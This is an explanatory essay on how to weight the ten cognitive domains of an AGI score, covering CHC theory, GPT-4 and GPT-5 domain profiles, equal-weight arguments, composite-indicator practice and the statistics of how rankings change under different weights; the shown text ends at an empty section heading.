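# How to weight cognitive abilities in an AGI score: equal shares, g-loadings, clinical practice or predictive validity

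## What is an AGI score, and what do its weights do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose mental abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about what would count as reaching it, and without an agreed target nobody can say how far off it is. An AGI score is one attempt to set that target. Its designers borrow methods psychologists use to test people. They list the main mental abilities, test an AI system on each, and combine the results into one percentage, where 100% stands for a well-educated adult.

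The best-known AGI score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which splits general intelligence into ten abilities and gives each 10% of the total. These shares are the weights, and they set how much the result for each ability affects the overall score. The test results don't determine the weights, so somebody has to choose them, and a different choice can turn the same results into a different percentage.

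### Three levels of human ability

The ten parts derive from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll and arranges human mental abilities in three levels. Suppose the children in a school class take many short tests, such as spelling, continuing a number pattern, repeating back a string of digits and finding the way through a paper maze. Each test measures a narrow ability. Some narrow abilities go together closely, so children who spell well mostly also punctuate correctly and understand what they read. Psychologists group a cluster like this into a broad ability, in this case reading and writing. The broad abilities also go together, but more loosely, so a child who reads well is more likely than not to be above average with numbers. That overall tendency is the third level, the general factor, or *g*.

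Researchers have identified more than eighty narrow abilities and about eight broad ones, according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. The broad abilities are acquired knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems (fluid reasoning), working memory, learning efficiency, fluency in recalling what one has learned, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. Longer lists add reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge.

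The pattern behind the third level is called the positive manifold: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts that Charles Spearman noticed it in children's school grades early in the twentieth century, and that researchers have since found it in many cultures and populations. The tendency is strong but has exceptions. *g versus c* points to an archive of hundreds of correlation tables from intelligence tests, many of which contain pairs of items with weak, zero or negative correlations.

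Researchers derive *g* from the pattern using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many tests. The dimension that accounts for the largest share of what the tests have in common is *g*. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, calls it "psychometric *g*" to distinguish the statistical result from whatever in the brain might produce it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. The rest comes from more specific abilities and measurement error. Some tests reflect *g* more than others. A test's *g*-loading is its correlation with *g*, which researchers estimate from a particular sample of people taking a particular set of tests.

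Most researchers accept *g* as a description of the positive manifold, but its nature remains in dispute. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists rival accounts, from Spearman's "mental energy" to mental speed. Some researchers treat *g* as a cause of test performance and others as a consequence.

Cattell, Horn and Carroll, after whom the theory is named, also disagreed about *g*. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction and not a real ability of the human brain. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, though he conceded in print that it might be a mathematical artifact. Cattell preferred several general capacities to a single one. According to McGrew, the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the common label in 1999 so that the people revising two intelligence tests could talk to each other, and both Horn and Carroll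 later grew annoyed that it suggested a formal union of their theories. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". The disagreement matters for an AGI score because someone who sides with Carroll can weight each broad ability by how closely it tracks *g*, while on Horn's view there is nothing above the broad abilities to weight them by.

*g* summarises how people differ from one another. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a single overall score loses comparatively little information about a person, and its exact weights matter less than one might think. An AI system's abilities need not be related in this way, because its makers may have trained it very well in one and hardly at all in another.

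### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth across abilities and depth in each. To make this testable, they adapted ten broad abilities into ten domains and described tasks for each, modelled on tests that psychologists give people. Some are very simple. A grader might ask whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, or introduce the system to somebody and ask for her name the next day.

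The framework specifies tasks instead of providing a fixed dataset with an automatic score. Its designers chose this because a system can do well on a particular dataset without having mastered the task behind it. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two graders may therefore arrive at different scores.

They graded two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Each domain is worth up to 10 points, so a model's total is its percentage score.

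| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned recipe | 0 | 7 |
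| Working memory | Holding and changing information in current attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
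| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In the row for reasoning, GPT-5 has a domain score of 70 out of 100, which contributes 7 points to the total. The ten domain scores make up the system's domain profile. GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged".

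An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, the figure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes; the current version gives 57%. The smallest step in the grading is one point, so a single changed grade could explain the difference. A larger limitation is that the grades date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only those two in August 2026. The table is useful for showing how weights act on a real profile, but it is out of date as a measure of current AI.

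The choice to use ten domains affects the weights. The two memory domains correspond to learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, which psychologists used to treat as a single broad ability and later separated on the evidence. With equal shares, the separation raises the weight of long-term memory from one share to two. If the two domains are merged by averaging their scores, and each of the resulting nine domains gets one ninth of the weight, GPT-5 scores 61% on the same grades. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten domains to two, fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, to model mathematically how people and AI influence each other's thinking. An AGI score based on only those two domains would be very different.

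The research behind CHC theory therefore supports the list of abilities much better than it supports their weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, similarly distinguishes CHC theory, which arose independently of any argument about AI, from the adaptation of the tests, the weighting and the decision about when to certify a system as AGI, which are later choices made for AI.

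Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of the score. It does not measure the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation or of how fast AI will spread through the economy. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They also exclude motor skill and touch, because they want to test the mind, not the body. They leave out autonomous action too, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* faults the definition for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

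The human benchmark is one well-educated person, not the combined expertise of all well-educated people, which would be a far higher standard. But a score of 100% requires mastery in every domain, so it describes a highly proficient individual, and many people with a college degree would fall short of it. The example tasks are in English and reflect the assumptions of an English-speaking culture.

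### Unequal weights inside the equal shares

Each domain counts for 10%, and Hendrycks and colleagues divided its 10 points among its smaller parts, mostly in unequal shares. The last column gives GPT-5's points in the same order as the parts.

| Domain | Parts and available points | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
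| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across senses 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
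| Memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4, 0 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0, 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| Speed | Ten tasks at 1 point each | 3 in total |

Induction, or finding the rule behind a set of examples, makes up 40% of the reasoning domain, and adaptation makes up 10%. The standard test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each move was right or wrong. Speech recognition makes up 40% of the auditory processing domain.

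Parts can also be compared across domains, because a part's weight in the AGI score is its share of the domain multiplied by the domain's weight. Transcribing speech is 40% of a domain worth 10%, so it counts for 4% of the score, as much as induction and four times as much as adaptation. The quality of a synthetic voice counts for 3%, three times as much as planning. These weights are judgments of importance, although the scheme's main feature is that it makes no such judgments between domains. They also change with the domain weights. If reasoning's share doubled to 20%, induction would rise to 8% of the total, even if no one had argued that it should.

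The weights within each domain affect the score most in auditory processing. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points there, with full marks for speech recognition, two thirds for voice, and nothing for speech sounds, rhythm or music. If the five parts counted equally, the same grades would give it 33 out of 100 in the domain instead of 60. Weighting the parts equally in all ten domains would lower GPT-5's AGI score from 57% to 53% and GPT-4's from 27% to 26%. This comparison is crude, partly because some of the unequal points simply follow the number of tasks (fluency has 6 points and six kinds of fluency). Still, a 4-point drop is not trivial, and the headline figure of 10% per domain does not reveal the weights that cause it.

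Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as one of many possible configurations, chosen for breadth, and accept that more discretionary schemes could be reasonable. They also recommend reporting a system's profile along with its AGI score.

### What a weighted average does to a profile

The AGI score is a weighted average. Write *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ for the ten domain scores, each from 0 to 100, and *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ for the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Then

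AGI score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀.

When every weight is 0.1, this is the ordinary average. GPT-5's scores in mathematics (100), on-the-spot reasoning (70) and memory storage (0) are enough to illustrate the effect of other weights.

| Weights for mathematics, reasoning, storage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | (100 + 70 + 0) ÷ 3 | 56.7 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20 + 28 + 0 | 48 |
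| 50%, 40%, 10% | 50 + 28 + 0 | 78 |

The system is the same in all three rows. Reasoning has the same weight in the last two, so their 30-point difference comes entirely from moving 30 percentage points of weight from storage to mathematics. Under the formula, moving weight from one domain to another changes the score by the amount of weight moved, multiplied by the difference between the two domain scores. Mathematics and storage differ by 100 points, the largest possible difference, so each percentage point of weight moved between them changes the AGI score by one point. Mathematics and reasoning differ by 30 points, so the same move changes it by 0.3 points.

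Weights have no effect on a flat profile. A system with 70 in every domain scores 70 under any weights. People who disagree about the weights can therefore agree that a perfect score requires 100 in every domain, provided that each of them gives every domain some weight. They can still disagree about how far a system is from that score, and the possible disagreement grows as the profile becomes more uneven. For GPT-5 it is large even with moderate weights. If every domain must count for between 5% and 15%, its score can range from 43.5% to 70.5%. The highest score comes from putting 15% on each of its five best domains and 5% on each of the others, and the lowest comes from doing the opposite.

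## Why would every ability get the same weight?

Moderate changes in the weights can put GPT-5's score anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%, so a designer who gives every domain exactly 10% needs a reason. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth". People who build composite scores in other fields also argue that equal weights are the neutral choice when nobody has good evidence for anything else, and that they are easy to check and hard to rig. Breadth is the best of these arguments, but it doesn't fully justify an equal-weight average.

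### Breadth

Equal weights suit a score meant to separate general from specialised ability, because only they minimise the highest score a narrow system can get. With ten domains at 10% each, a system with full marks in five and nothing in the rest scores 50%, whichever five they are. Under any unequal weights, the five heaviest domains carry more than half of the total, so a system that had mastered only those would score above 50%. The same reasoning applies to a system that has mastered three domains, or eight.

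An average is still a poor measure of breadth. A system that scores 50 in all ten domains averages 50%, the same as one that scores 100 in five domains and 0 in the other five, although the first is clearly broader. Counting the domains in which a system reaches a threshold would measure breadth directly. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) includes a similar measure in its index of autonomy and general ability for AI agents: the fraction of task families in which an agent's average quality reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 50 in each of the ten domains, GPT-5 would pass five and GPT-4 two. With a threshold of 70, they would pass four and one. A count with a threshold of 50 ignores progress from 0 to 49, but it does measure breadth, which equal weights are supposed to protect.

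In their discussion section, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the total as a convenience that could mislead, because a simple sum can hide a critical failure. Their example is a system with an AGI score of 90% but 0% for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest components hold back, and they call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current models. That is hard to reconcile with giving memory storage and speed the same weight. Someone who cares about breadth could still give a bottleneck more than 10%, though a narrow system with a good memory would then look a little more general than it is.

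### Neutrality

The neutrality argument is that giving hearing and vision different weights looks arbitrary if nobody can show that one matters more to general intelligence than the other. It relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat options alike when they have no reason to favour one.

If a grader doesn't know the right weights for the ten domains and has no more reason to expect a high weight for one than for another, their best guess for each weight is 10%. Their expected score for GPT-5 is therefore 57%, the same as with equal weights. But if every possible set of weights is equally likely, the score has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so ignorance about the weights supports reporting a wide range at least as much as reporting a single number.

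The argument also assumes that the grader has no reason to think one ability matters more than another. A grader with even a weak reason to think that reasoning matters more than reaction time should no longer expect both to deserve 10%. Reynolds (2025) proposes unequal weights partly because he assumes that some abilities depend on others. Equal weights often rank people in nearly the same order as carefully estimated ones, but that is no reason to think the abilities are equally important.

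### Weights as exchange rates

A more basic objection is that equal weights are not neutral. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to combining many statistics into one figure, for example to rank countries by competitiveness. According to the handbook, equal weighting implies that every component is worth the same, and it can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the choice. The handbook treats all weights as value judgments, whatever method produced them.

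In a weighted sum, the weights determine how many points gained in one domain make up for a point lost in another, though people usually read them as measures of importance. If a system loses one point in a domain with weight *w*₁, it can restore its total by gaining *w*₁/*w*₂ points in a domain with weight *w*₂. With equal weights the ratio is 1, so a point gained in any domain makes up for a point lost in any other.

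Equal weights can imply odd trade-offs, as they do in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries. The index gives health, education and income one third each. Before 2010, when the UN replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, it placed life expectancy on a scale from 25 to 85 years and income per head on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $40,000. One more year of life expectancy therefore raised a country's score as much as a 10.5% rise in income. This made a year of life worth about $105 in a country with an average income of $1,000 and about $3,150 in a country with $30,000, whether or not anyone believed those values were right. The values depend on the scales as much as on the weights. If the scale for life expectancy had started at 45 instead of 25, the same weights would have made a year of life worth about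 16% of income.

In the AGI score, ten points of speed count as much as ten points of reasoning. Pointer fluency, one of the ten speed tasks, is worth ten points in the speed domain and 1% of the AGI score. A grader might test it by asking the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Planning is worth ten points in the reasoning domain and also 1% of the AGI score. Its example task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities, with fixed stays, limited direct flights and a friend to meet on certain days. A system that lost the ability to plan but learned to draw circles quickly would keep the same AGI score. Somebody may be willing to defend that result, but a designer who adopts equal shares accepts it either way.

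The AGI score has one advantage over the HDI. A score of 100 in any domain means the level of a well-educated adult, so the tops of the ten scales are reasonably comparable. Scores below 100 are less comparable because they depend on how many points the designers gave each task.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Equal weights may not give the components equal influence on the result. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined this for six composite indicators, including the HDI and two university rankings, in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They calculated each component's "main effect", the share of the variation in the total that it can account for by itself. The main effects hardly ever matched the declared weights. A component that barely varies has little influence on a ranking, however large its weight, and a component that correlates with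 others picks up some of their influence. Because of these correlations, the designers often could not have given the components their announced importance with any other weights.

Two models are too few for such a calculation, but the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows that an ability's influence on the score can differ from its weight. Reasoning accounts for 7 of the 30 points, mathematics and auditory processing for 6 each, visual processing and reading/writing for 4 each, working memory for 2, and general knowledge for 1. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed account for none, although together they hold 30% of the weight.

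Overlap between the domains adds to the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that, in their tests, advanced mathematics also requires reasoning, questions about other people's mental states also require general knowledge, and following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory. A system that improves at reasoning may therefore also gain points in mathematics, which gives reasoning more than its nominal 10%.

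I doubt that this sinks equal shares for an AGI score, whose main job is to measure distance from a fixed standard.

For that purpose, memory storage counts in full. It accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks, more than any other domain. The kind of influence that Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measured matters when people use the score to rank models.

### Weights that nobody can tune

Equal shares also guard against a designer who adjusts the weights until a favoured system wins. GPT-5 scores 100 in mathematics, 70 in reasoning and 0 in memory storage. With equal weights, a hypothetical rival scoring 60 in each would beat it by 60 to 56.7. With 50% on mathematics, 40% on reasoning and 10% on storage, GPT-5 would win by 78 to 60, so its maker would have an obvious motive to argue that mathematics deserves half the weight. Equal shares leave no weights to adjust, and anyone can check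 the total by hand.

Equal weighting still lets the designer choose the list of domains. Suppose the designer splits mathematics in two, with arithmetic and algebra in one domain and geometry, probability and calculus in the other. GPT-5 has full marks in both, so with eleven equal shares its score rises from 57% to 61%. The shares are still equal, but the weight of mathematics has nearly doubled. CHC theory limits this kind of change, because psychologists drew up its broad abilities long before anyone had a stake in GPT-5's result. It doesn't limit how points are divided within each domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues decided themselves.

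A designer protects against tuning by fixing the weights before the results are in, and this works with unequal weights too. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that the weights, unlike CHC theory itself, are a discretionary choice made for the AI test, and that the designers must disclose them as one. The argument draws on sociologists of measurement, who hold that putting unlike qualities on one scale takes value judgments that can't be seen in the finished number.

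Disclosure in this sense covers more than the weights. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. Revisions should leave a record and should not apply to results that are already known. Hendrycks and colleagues meet some of these requirements, because they publish every weight and admit that other weights would be reasonable. Aguilera Briones still rates their definition only "partial" on stability over time, partly because the weights remain open to change. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these ratings, which one person assigned and which the paper presents as a demonstration that others have yet to repeat.

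### How other AI scores divide the total

Equal shares are common in AI scores, but designers apply them to very different lists of abilities or tasks. Chojecki's "cognitive core" score is an equally weighted average of a set of domains modelled on CHC theory. He also assumes, as an axiom, that swapping the results of two task families must leave a general score unchanged. His worked formula gives each family its own weight, so it satisfies this axiom only if the weights are equal.

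Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also start from CHC theory but weight abilities differently. They use a generality score to help judge whether an AI system is a plausible model of human thinking. Because they regard the body as central to human cognition, they give half the weight to quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language, and the other half to sensorimotor abilities such as touch and movement. A model that fully covers the four cognitive domains but has no body scores 50%. It would score 80% if sensorimotor ability counted as one of five equal domains. Hendrycks and colleagues give touch and movement no weight.

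Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped equal weights and then returned to them within one year. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a…*, version 4.0 used four equal categories. In June the company published the weights for version 4.1, which ranged from 20% for a test of practical professional tasks to 4% for avoiding invented answers. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 had unequal categories, and version 5 returned to four equal ones.

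| Score | Parts | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| AGI score | Ten domains | 10% each |
| Cognitive core | Domains modelled on CHC theory | Equal |
| Generality score | Four cognitive domains | 12.5% each |
| | Sensory and motor abilities | 50% |
| Intelligence Index 4.0 | Agents, programming, scientific reasoning, general | 25% each |
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | Agents, general | 30% each |
| | Coding, scientific reasoning | 20% each |
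| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Knowledge work, coding, science, general | 25% each |

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives its four areas equal weight, but the parts within them have unequal weights. The AGI score treats its ten abilities in much the same way. Within knowledge work, one test counts for 15% of the whole index and two others for 5% each, according to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*. The index mainly tests text in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech separately, so transcribing speech, which earns up to 4% of the AGI score, adds nothing to the index.

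Equal shares limit how much a score's designers can tune it, but companies can also cheat by training their models on the test questions. If some tests are easier to game than others, giving them all the same weight rewards the companies that game them. Partly to prevent such gaming, Artificial Analysis raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% in version 4.3 of its index. The figure is 60% in version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

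Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, and chooses and weights the capabilities in each one for that field. Da Pelo and colleagues also fit the weights to the purpose. When they compare a system's accuracy, errors and response times with people's, they suggest weighting each by a third if the evaluator has no particular emphasis. Their final score is meant to show whether a system can help to explain human psychology, so they give 50% to how closely its mechanisms match those in theories of the mind, and 25% each to generality and performance. They accept that other aims would justify other weights, and they report how the result changes under alternatives.

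## When does changing the weights change the ranking?

Da Pelo and colleagues check their result under other weights, which takes little effort. For human test scores, such a check seldom reveals much, because two differently weighted totals of the same mental tests usually put people in nearly the same order, as psychologists have known since the 1930s. If the same were true of AI models, the choice between equal and unequal weights would change a model's score but hardly ever its rank. But the human result depends on conditions that AI models can easily fail to meet.

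### Why weights seldom matter for people

The statistician S. S. Wilks proved the general result in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. The proof doesn't depend on any data set. It also doesn't assume an outside outcome for the total to predict, and people building an AGI score don't have one either. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, restates the result as follows: with enough positively correlated tests, virtually any weighted total leads to the same predictions. Positive correlation makes the tests partial substitutes for each other, so moving weight between them has little effect on a child's rank in the class.

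Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan looked for the effect in real data in 1974. They took measurements that might predict an outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, and standardised them by rescaling each to the same average and spread. They decided beforehand whether a high value on each measurement should raise or lower the prediction, then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each example. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcome, from Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

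| Outcome | Measurements | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 graduate students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

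The two figures for judges in the second row come from two groups who predicted the grades of the same 90 students. Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights did better than random ones. The last column overstates the accuracy of the best weights, because a statistician fitted them to the same cases they predict. On new cases, fitted weights reached only 0.57 for grades and 0.38 for faculty ratings, which is worse than equal weights. Dawes explains the pattern by a "flat maximum", meaning that large changes in the weights near the best set reduce accuracy very little.

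The first row fits less well, because equal weights account for about 12% of the variance in diagnoses and the best weights for about 21%, even on fresh cases. The table measures how well a total predicts an outcome, and two totals can predict about equally well while ranking people differently. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, uses an identity that lets us check how similar the totals are. A total's correlation with the outcome equals the best total's correlation with the outcome, multiplied by the correlation between the two totals. Dividing the equal-weight column by the best-weight column therefore gives the correlation between the equal-weight and best-weight totals, which is 0.74 for diagnosis, 0.87 for grades and 0.89 for faculty ratings. These correlations are high, but many people could still change places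 in the ranking.

Wainer tried to prove that equal weights must do well. He assumed uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that replacing every coefficient with 0.5 would lose an expected 1/96 of the outcome's variance per predictor, or about one percentage point. The figure should be 1/48, because his integral leaves out the probability density of the coefficients. Rozeboom credits a correction of the theorem to Laughlin in 1978, and raises a more serious objection. When predictors are uncorrelated, their squared coefficients add up to the share of variance they explain, which can't exceed 1. Coefficients that average 0.5 contribute more than 0.25 each on average, so the assumptions can hold for three predictors at most. An AGI score has ten domains, so Wainer's theorem doesn't apply to it.

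Ree, Carretta and Earles use illustrative examples of Wilks's theorem in *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) to argue that the rank order stays almost constant whatever the weights. They conclude that the weights don't matter in top-down decisions, such as when an employer ranks applicants by their total and hires from the top of the list.

### Calculating how far two rankings agree

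A short calculation shows how much the agreement depends on the correlations. Suppose every ability is standardised to a variance of 1 and every pair of abilities has the same correlation, *r*. Let *w* and *v* be two sets of weights, each adding up to 1. Let *w·v* be the sum *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, and let *w·w* be the sum of the squared weights in *w*.

The covariance of the two composites is the sum, over every pairing of an ability in one composite with an ability in the other, of the two weights multiplied by the correlation between the abilities. Where an ability meets itself, the correlation is 1, and these terms add up to *w·v*. All the products of weights together add up to 1 × 1 = 1, so the terms for different abilities add up to *r*(1 − *w·v*). The covariance is therefore

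*w·v* + *r*(1 − *w·v*) = (1 − *r*)*w·v* + *r*.

Putting *w* in place of *v* gives the variance of the first composite, (1 − *r*)*w·w* + *r*, and the variance of the second has the same form. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

correlation = [(1 − *r*)*w·v* + *r*] ÷ √{[(1 − *r*)*w·w* + *r*] × [(1 − *r*)*v·v* + *r*]}.

Dawes notes that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. The formula gives the same value.

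Let *w* be ten equal shares and let *v* be 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6%, an unequal set that rests partly on *g*-loadings. Then *w·w* and *w·v* are both 0.1, and *v·v* is 0.1084. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.4, a moderate figure for human abilities, the two composites correlate at 0.46 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.46504), or about 0.995. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the composites correlate at 0.1 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.1084), or about 0.96.

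If scores follow a bell curve, about one in thirty randomly chosen pairs of people will change places when the correlation is 0.995, and about one in eleven when it is 0.96. The chance that a pair changes places is the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by 180 degrees.

More extreme weights lower the agreement, and so does a lower *r*. The table compares three sets with equal shares.

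| Weights compared with ten equal shares | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0 | *r* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6% | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 18% on five abilities, 2% on the other five | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 55% on one ability, 5% on each of the others | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

When abilities correlate as they do in humans, even putting more than half the weight on one ability gives a ranking fairly close to the equal-weight ranking. Without those correlations, the same weights give a very different ranking. Slightly negative correlations reduce agreement with the equal-weight ranking more than any of the weights in the first column do.

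Rozeboom's approximation gives the same numbers and separates the two influences. The squared correlation between a weighted and an equal-weight composite is 1 ÷ [1 + *u*(1 − *α*)], which is exact when every pair of abilities has the same correlation. The unevenness of the weights, *u*, is their variance divided by the square of their average, which is 0.084 for the unequal set above. *α* is a standard index of how consistently the tests agree, and it rises with the correlations and with the number of tests. Ten tests correlating at 0.4 have an *α* of 0.87, which removes most of the effect of the weights. At *r* = 0, *α* is 0 and the weights have their full effect.

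Rozeboom mainly warns that a single correlation can hide structure. Suppose the ten abilities form two clusters of five. Abilities correlate at 0.9 within a cluster and at 0 between clusters, so the average is still 0.4. If the unequal set puts its five heavy weights on one cluster, its composite correlates with the equal-weight composite at about 0.96 instead of 0.995, as low as if the abilities were uncorrelated. Whether a change of weights is harmless therefore depends on both the average correlation and whether the change favours a group of abilities that correlate strongly with each other.

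### Why AI models may differ

These results all describe a large population, and most assume positive correlations. Neither condition is safe to rely on for AI models, because only a few are worth comparing at any one time, their profiles are uneven, and people compare them one by one.

With two models, the correlation between composites is not meaningful. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation is +1 if the models keep their order and −1 if they swap. With four models there are six pairs, and a single swap can change which model ranks as the most general. Such changes matter less to an employer who hires the best hundred of a thousand applicants, because a few swaps near the cut-off barely change the quality of the group.

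The correlations may also be negative. The strongest argument for this comes from a paper on decisions, McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978). McClelland accepts the equal-weight theorems but thinks people apply them to the wrong task, because regression aims to predict well for everybody, whereas a choice aims to find the best option. An option that is no better than some rival on any attribute, and worse on at least one, can be ruled out whatever the weights. Among the remaining options, being ahead of a rival on one attribute means being behind on another, so the attributes tend to correlate negatively even if they correlate positively among all the options. Grades and test scores go together among all applicants to a graduate school, but the hard cases for an admissions committee are those with high grades and low test scores, or the reverse.

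If *k* attributes all correlate equally with one another, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten domains. McClelland simulated sets of undominated options and found that with three or more attributes, the average correlation was close to this minimum, however severe the trade-offs were. The right-hand column of the table above, at −0.1, is therefore the relevant one for such a set. In that column, even the moderate unequal weights yield a correlation of 0.72, so about one pair in four changes order.

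Dawes and McClelland both discuss a case from the 1970s, when Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped the Denver police choose a new handgun bullet. The policymakers couldn't agree on the importance of stopping an attacker, limiting injury and protecting bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. Dawes considers this a success because every party accepted the bullet. McClelland reanalysed ratings of 80 bullets on stopping power and injury. He found that if stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, a buyer who used equal weights would choose a bullet worth only 65% as much as the best one by the buyer's own values. The loss was smaller in a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes. Under a Californian motoring club's weights, the best car scored 68 and the car selected by equal weights scored 59.

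McClelland's argument applies only partly to AI models. His simulated options lie on smooth curves that he chose for convenience. AI models don't have to trade one ability for another, since a developer can improve hearing and reasoning in the same new model. In a pool of models from several years, the newer ones will probably be better in almost every domain, so the domains will correlate positively. Negative correlations are more likely among close rivals released at about the same time, whose order people care about most. McClelland also shows that choosing the wrong option may lose little value. With weak trade-offs, equal weights still secure at least 92% of the best achievable value, and weights that only get the order of importance right do well in most of his cases.

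The theorems also assume standardised components, whereas an AGI score uses the raw domain scores. Standardising would make each model's score depend on which other models were in the comparison, and 100 would no longer represent a well-educated adult.

### Exact rules for two models

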